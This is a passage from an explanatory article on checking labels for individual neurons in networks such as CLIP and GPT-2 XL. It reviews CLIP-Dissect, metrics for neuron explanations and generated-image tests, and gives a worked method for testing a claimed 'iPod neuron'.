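B is the set of images that activate the neuron most, and p(t | B) is the product of the label's probabilities for those images. The second term, with weight λ, favours specific labels by penalising those that are probable for any image. In an invented example, B contains three photographs, and for each one "iPod" has a probability of 0.4 and "gadget" 0.5. The products are 0.064 and 0.125, so "gadget" fits better. But if "gadget" has a general probability of 0.01, "iPod" has one of 0.0001, and λ is 1, then "iPod" scores 6.5 and "gadget" 2.5.

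The final version of the measure replaces the fixed set B with each image's probability of belonging to B. An image with a probability of zero has no effect on the first term. A photograph of an iPod that doesn't activate the neuron therefore doesn't count against the label "iPod", and the method is unlikely to reveal that a neuron doesn't respond to half of all iPods.

The method named every neuron in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng measured its accuracy on output neurons, whose correct labels are the names of their classes. For 267 output neurons of a scene classifier, the method chose exactly the right label 58 percent of the time, against 44 percent for Network Dissection, a 2017 method that needs images with every object outlined. The right label was always among the options, so the other 42 percent of its labels were wrong or at least inexact. For 500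 randomly chosen neurons, the labels were a good match 65.5 percent of the time on average.

### Naming CLIP's neurons with CLIP

CLIP-Dissect can label neurons in any image network, including CLIP itself. But when it labels CLIP's own neurons, CLIP's matching errors in the first step can lead to wrong labels. For example, CLIP matches the picture of the apple with the handwritten note to "iPod", so the picture gets a high value in the "iPod" column of P. If a neuron responds strongly to the note, the program counts the picture as evidence for the label "iPod". A neuron that responds only to the written word could therefore get this label. If people had marked which pictures show an iPod, the apple picture would have counted against the label.

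There is a second problem if the same CLIP model supplies both the neuron and the embeddings. The invented neuron from earlier fires for small white objects and adds 3 points to the score for "iPod". When a bar of soap activates it, the neuron itself improves CLIP's match between the soap and "iPod". The program then treats the soap as slightly iPod-like and finds that the neuron fires for iPod-like things. The label looks like a description of the pictures, but it partly describes the neuron's effect on the output.

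Using a different CLIP model for the embeddings would remove the second problem but not the first, because other CLIP models also respond to text in images. It is safest to test the label on images that people have sorted by what they show.

### Which scores can tell a good label from a bad one

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examined 18 scores that researchers have used to judge labels and showed that they all compare the neuron's activation for each input with whether the concept is present in that input. The paper treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, which swaps the familiar meanings of "precision" and "recall". Its "recall" is the share of firings with the concept, which we defined earlier as precision, and its "precision" is the hit rate. We use the earlier definitions below.

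The simplest example is a neuron that fires only for pets. The six images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of images where the concept is present and the neuron fires, divided by the number where either or both are true.

| Label | Precision | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
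| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU identifies "pet" as the right label, because precision can't rule out "animal", which is too general, and the hit rate can't rule out "dog" or "cat", which are too specific. The most common way to check a label is to show people the images that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits. This measures only precision, so it can't detect when a label is too general.

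Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. They start with a neuron's correct label. In the missing labels test, they randomly remove the concept from half of the inputs marked as containing it, as if the label were too specific. In the extra labels test, they mark about as many additional inputs at random, as if it were too general. A useful score should fall both times. The table gives the percentage of real neurons, in vision and language models, for which it fell by more than 0.001:

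| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7 | 0.0 | No |
| Hit rate | 45.7 | 99.8 | No |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | Yes |
| Average precision, predicting firing from the concept | 95.6 | 99.5 | Yes |
| Average precision, predicting the concept from activation | 99.2 | 95.6 | Borderline |
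| AUC, predicting firing from the concept | 95.0 | 59.2 | No |
| AUC, predicting the concept from activation | 52.8 | 100.0 | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8 | 99.3 | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | No |

To pass, a score had to exceed 90 percent on both tests, with real neurons and with simulated ideal ones. The borderline score fell short only for simulated neurons that fire on exactly half of the inputs. This would hardly matter for a concept like iPods, which appear in far fewer than half of images.

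AUC is the area under the curve of hit rate against false alarm rate. When activation is used to predict the concept, AUC equals the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. Suppose a neuron responds equally to 500 iPods and 500 parking meters in a million images, and to nothing else. For the label "iPod", F1 is only 0.67, but AUC is 0.99975 because parking meters appear in so few of the images without iPods. Both objects are rare in this example, and Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures in the table to rare concepts.

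The choice of inputs can also make a good scoring method less reliable. Correlation passes both tests on a random sample, but its result on the extra labels test dropped from 99.9 to 60.3 percent when half of the sample came from the strongest 0.2 percent of activations. Researchers often use such samples to save labelling effort.

Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with known functions, such as output neurons. Correlation did best, followed by cosine similarity, average precision, and then F1 and IoU. Cosine similarity had done badly at choosing labels in CLIP-Dissect, possibly because CLIP's match values differ little between unrelated images and so are noisier than labels that record whether an object is present.

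### Testing a label on generated images

Photographs that match an unusual label can be hard to find, so *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of it. It runs the network on these pictures and on ordinary control photographs, then compares the neuron's average-pooled activations on the two sets. It reports the AUC and, as a second score, the difference in mean activation divided by the standard deviation for the control photographs.

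Kopf and colleagues checked this on output neurons of four networks. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs did, but the two ranges of activation overlapped considerably.

They then compared three labelling methods on the second-to-last layers of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's labels had average AUCs from 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT's ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, but it has an advantage because it chooses labels by AUC. MILAN, which trains a model to caption a neuron's strongest images, had average AUCs from 0.44 to 0.65. It often produced labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can't usefully draw. *LINE* (2026), a newer method based on language models, generates images for its candidate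 labels much as the benchmark does, so its scores on this benchmark may also be inflated.

This procedure exposes labels that are no better than random well, but it is a much weaker test of detection. An AUC of 0.98 means that, on average, 2 percent of the control images, or about 20,000 in a million, activate the neuron more strongly than a picture of the label does. Both scores also fail the missing labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable with generated images, because nobody knows which control photographs also contain the concept. The generator may also draw the iPod with its name or Apple's logo on it, and the neuron may respond to those.

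### Misses and false alarms of written explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested neuron labels directly for errors. OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model, and to score each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent.

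To find misses, the researchers had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. To find false alarms, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them. The average hit rate was 0.64 and the average precision was 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The precision depends on how many sentences of each kind the researchers collected, so it could differ in ordinary text. Even so, GPT-4 had rated these explanations most highly, and among them a higher rating did not go with a higher F1 (correlation −0.1).

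The ratings were unreliable because each was based on only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but if one passage in 10,000 contains that year, there is only about a 0.05 percent chance that any of the five random passages does. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by making half of the test sentences for such a label contain "2001".

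They also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the labelled neurons. They gave it a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and set the chosen neurons to the values they take when the year is 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing them by how closely their activations followed the concept worked much better, but it took hundreds of neurons, and they found no task where changing a single neuron was enough.

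### Testing "this is an iPod neuron"

Someone looking for a promising channel in RN50x4 can use the browser that Bocini (2025) built in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* because OpenAI's Microscope was no longer available. For each neuron in the last convolutional layer, it shows the 100 ImageNet images that activate it most. These images suggest a label, but the label should be tested on different images. If someone searches thousands of neurons and keeps the best match, it will look good on the images they searched partly by luck.

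The tester first writes down the claim, such as "The highest activation of channel N at any position, after the ReLU, exceeds 5 only if the photograph shows at least part of a physical iPod of any model." They also decide whether a drawing counts and name the image collection on which the claim should hold. Written labels are often too vague to test this way. More than 30 percent of the GPT-4 explanations that Huang and colleagues studied contain the phrase "related to". If the label is "iPod and related items", a tester who finds headphones among the false alarms can decide afterwards that they were included. Fixing the wording and the threshold beforehand prevents this.

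The next step is to sample images from every level of activation, as Goh and colleagues did, and have people label them without seeing the activations. This is especially important for labels chosen from the extremes. Dalal and colleagues, for instance, compared images above 80 percent of a neuron's maximum with images below 20 percent, so nothing in between influenced the label. The people should not know the proposed label either, because a blurry white rectangle looks more like an iPod to someone who expects one. Bocini's participants typed two words of their own to describe each image. A second person should label at least some of the same images, to show how often people disagree.

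Measuring the hit rate requires photos of iPods that were not found using the neuron or CLIP. An image search that uses a CLIP-like model would return mostly iPods that CLIP recognises, and the neuron probably fires for those. A better test set would be new photos of borrowed iPods of every model, taken in hands and pockets, on cluttered desks and from behind. Each iPod model should have its own hit rate, because an overall rate of 80 percent could mean that the neuron detects every Classic and Touch but misses every Shuffle.

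Random images rarely include the things most likely to fool the neuron, so the tester also collects hard negatives, meaning images that resemble the concept without containing it. For the iPod these include:

- other music players, remote controls and small phones
- white earphones and empty iPod packaging with the name covered
- Apple's logo on laptops and shop fronts
- the words "iPad", "tripod" and "podcast"

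The error rate on hard negatives shows how the neuron fails, but it isn't the false alarm rate for the collection. If the neuron fires for 30 percent of other music players, and 200 pictures in a collection of ten million show one, they produce 60 false alarms. In an electronics shop's catalogue, the same weakness could produce more false alarms than all other images combined.

### The device and the word in a two-by-two test

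The hard negatives leave out the most important confusion, which is between the device and its name. To separate them, the tester needs images with only the device, only the word, both, and neither. Covering the logo and lettering on an iPod gives the first kind, and a handwritten note on an apple gives the second. The following figures for a collection of ten million images are invented:

| Image contains | Share of images | Number | Share that activates the neuron | Firings |
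|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device only | 0.01% | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| Word only | 0.05% | 5,000 | 95% | 4,750 |
| Both | 0.01% | 1,000 | 98% | 980 |
| Neither | 99.93% | 9,993,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

The neuron fires for 6,630 images. Its name fits about 98 percent of them if it covers anything involving iPods, but only 1,780, or about 27 percent, show a device.

A careless tester would miss this. If all the test iPods came with their packaging and all the other images were random, the tester would compare only the last two rows. Those rows would give a hit rate of 98 percent and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, which suggests a precision of 91 percent.

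In images that contain the word "iPod", the neuron's firing is almost no evidence that the device is present. Of the 6,000 such images, 16.7 percent (1,000) show an iPod, compared with 17.1 percent of the 5,730 that activate the neuron. In images without the word, 800 of 900 firings come from a device, a precision of 89 percent. The tester could therefore use a separate program to find writing and ignore the neuron whenever "iPod" appears. This would detect unlabelled devices well, but it would find only 800 of the 2,000 iPods in the collection.

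The four firing rates are more useful than a single precision because a tester can use them to predict the precision on another collection. Suppose that 1 percent of the pictures on a website for second-hand electronics show only the device, 0.5 percent show only the word and 2 percent show both. With the same firing rates, about 85 percent of the firings would come from pictures that show a device. The prediction fails if the website's pictures differ in other ways, for example by including many more music players, so the tester should still check a sample of firings there.

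### How many images without iPods a test needs

A few hundred images are enough for the first three rows. With 200 photographs, a measured rate of 80 percent is accurate to within about 6 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The last row needs many more images because its rate is low and it covers nearly the whole collection.

Suppose the tester runs n images without iPods, drawn at random, and sees no false alarm. If the true false alarm rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result doesn't exclude with 95 percent confidence satisfies

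(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A test with 1,000 images and no false alarms therefore shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.3 percent. If one image in 10,000 shows an iPod and the neuron detects 90 percent of them, its precision could still be as low as 3 percent. For precision of at least 90 percent, the false-alarm rate must be below one in 100,000, and showing this takes about 300,000 images without a false alarm. A neuron whose true rate is one in 100,000 would average three false alarms in that many images and pass only 5 percent of the time, so in practice the neuron's rate must be lower than the limit or the test must be larger.

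People only need to check the images that make the neuron fire, which would be about 200 in a random sample of 300,000 from the collection above. The images must be independent of one another, because a thousand frames from one video of a kitchen provide little more evidence than a single picture.

### Changing the activation and comparing with a probe

To test whether CLIP uses the neuron, which none of these measurements shows, the tester ablates it and records how far the score for "iPod" exceeds the scores for close competitors, such as "remote control", in each of the two-by-two groups. If this lead shrinks for the device without the word, CLIP uses the neuron to recognise the device. If it shrinks only for the apple with the note, CLIP uses the neuron for the written name. The tester should repeat this with other neurons that are about as active on the same images, to check whether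 the effect is specific to this neuron. Huang and colleagues' explanations failed this kind of comparison with random neurons.

Comparing a neuron with a linear probe on the same layer shows whether the neuron is the best detector available. The comparison should use the same images for both, including the hard negatives, and thresholds that give equal false alarm rates. If the probe performs much better, that would be a practical reason to stop using the neuron, even if its label is accurate.

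Even a simple combination of neurons can be stronger evidence for a concept than a single neuron. In the scene classifier that Dalal and colleagues studied, one neuron labelled "skyscraper" was active on 99.4 percent of skyscraper pictures and 54.9 percent of the others. Requiring three more neurons to be active with it lowered these figures to 80.6 and 13.1 percent. Activity in the first neuron alone multiplied the odds that a picture showed a skyscraper by 1.8, while activity in all four multiplied them by 6.2. However, the combination missed almost a fifth of the skyscraper pictures.

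### Scoring a neuron on four properties

Bocini's master's thesis proposes a standard set of measurements for single neurons. He wrote it in the laboratory of Gabriel Kreiman, the co-author of the Halle Berry study. He examined ten neurons from the last convolutional block of RN50x4, including the one for Donald Trump, and gave each four scores between 0 and 1:

- Selectivity is the estimated probability that an image of the concept activates the neuron more than another image does.
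- Causality measures how far CLIP's embedding moves when he sets the neuron's activation to zero or doubles it.
- Robustness measures how well the average activation holds up when he adds noise, shuffles parts of the image, or alters pixels to mislead the network.
- Human consistency is the share of images, from those that strongly activate the neuron, that people recognise as the concept.

A combined score is the average of the four. These are the results for half of the neurons:

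| Neuron | Selectivity | Causality | Robustness | Human consistency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 | 0.533 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

All ten neurons have a selectivity of at least 0.999, but their other scores differ widely. This supports Bocini's main point that selectivity leaves out a lot, though the pattern partly follows from the design, since he chose the neurons for their high selectivity. The thesis collects about 30 clean images per concept by default, far too few to show how often a neuron fires falsely in a large collection.

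The robustness scores are the most useful warning for anyone who relies on a threshold. They average 0.24 and are based only on altered images in which people still recognised the concept. In the thesis's examples for the sailboat neuron, activations fell to between 9 and 38 percent of their original values. A threshold that works on clean photographs could therefore miss most noisy or damaged ones.

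The causality score doesn't show whether CLIP uses a neuron for its named concept. It measures how far the embedding moves but not in which direction, so a neuron that raised the scores of all captions equally could get a high causality score. The test also lacks a comparison with ordinary neurons from the same layer. Human consistency depends partly on word choice, because participants typed their answers. Some who saw a puppy may have typed "dog", which might not have counted.

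Bocini included artificial images optimised to activate each neuron in the human test. For the Trump neuron, these images produced the highest activations of all, but nobody recognised Trump in them. People recognised him in about 65 percent of the altered photographs. This is further evidence that the image that activates a neuron most strongly need not show anything a person would call by the neuron's name.

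Some of the thesis's statistical claims are weak. An average of the first three scores predicts human consistency better than selectivity does, but selectivity hardly varies among these neurons, and the rank correlation of 0.33 could easily be chance (p = 0.347). The thesis also reports a strong trade-off between causality and robustness, with a rank correlation of −0.76, but the correlation calculated from the scores in the thesis is about 0.02. The case for measuring several properties separately doesn't depend on either result, and the four scores are more informative than their average.

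### Which claims each test can support

Each of the five claims in the name "iPod neuron" needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Blind labels at every activation level, with precision at the base rate of use | Nearly all images above the threshold show an iPod |
| Exclusivity | Hard negatives and a large random sample | No firing for anything unrelated to iPods |
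| Object | Two-by-two test of device and word | The neuron fires for the device alone and not for the word alone |
| Use | Ablation, compared with similarly active neurons | The lead of "iPod" shrinks much more than for the other neurons |
| Completeness | Independently collected iPods, with a linear probe and CLIP's own answers for those the neuron misses | Few misses, and neither the probe nor CLIP recognises the iPods that the neuron misses |

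The neuron in the two-by-two example fails on the detection and object claims, although 98 percent of its firings involve iPods. It also fired 100 times for images with neither the device nor the word, and exclusivity depends on whether something unrelated, such as a parking meter, caused any of those firings. Exclusivity is the hardest claim to establish because it covers every possible image, and a test can only show that exceptions are rare in the collection the images came from.
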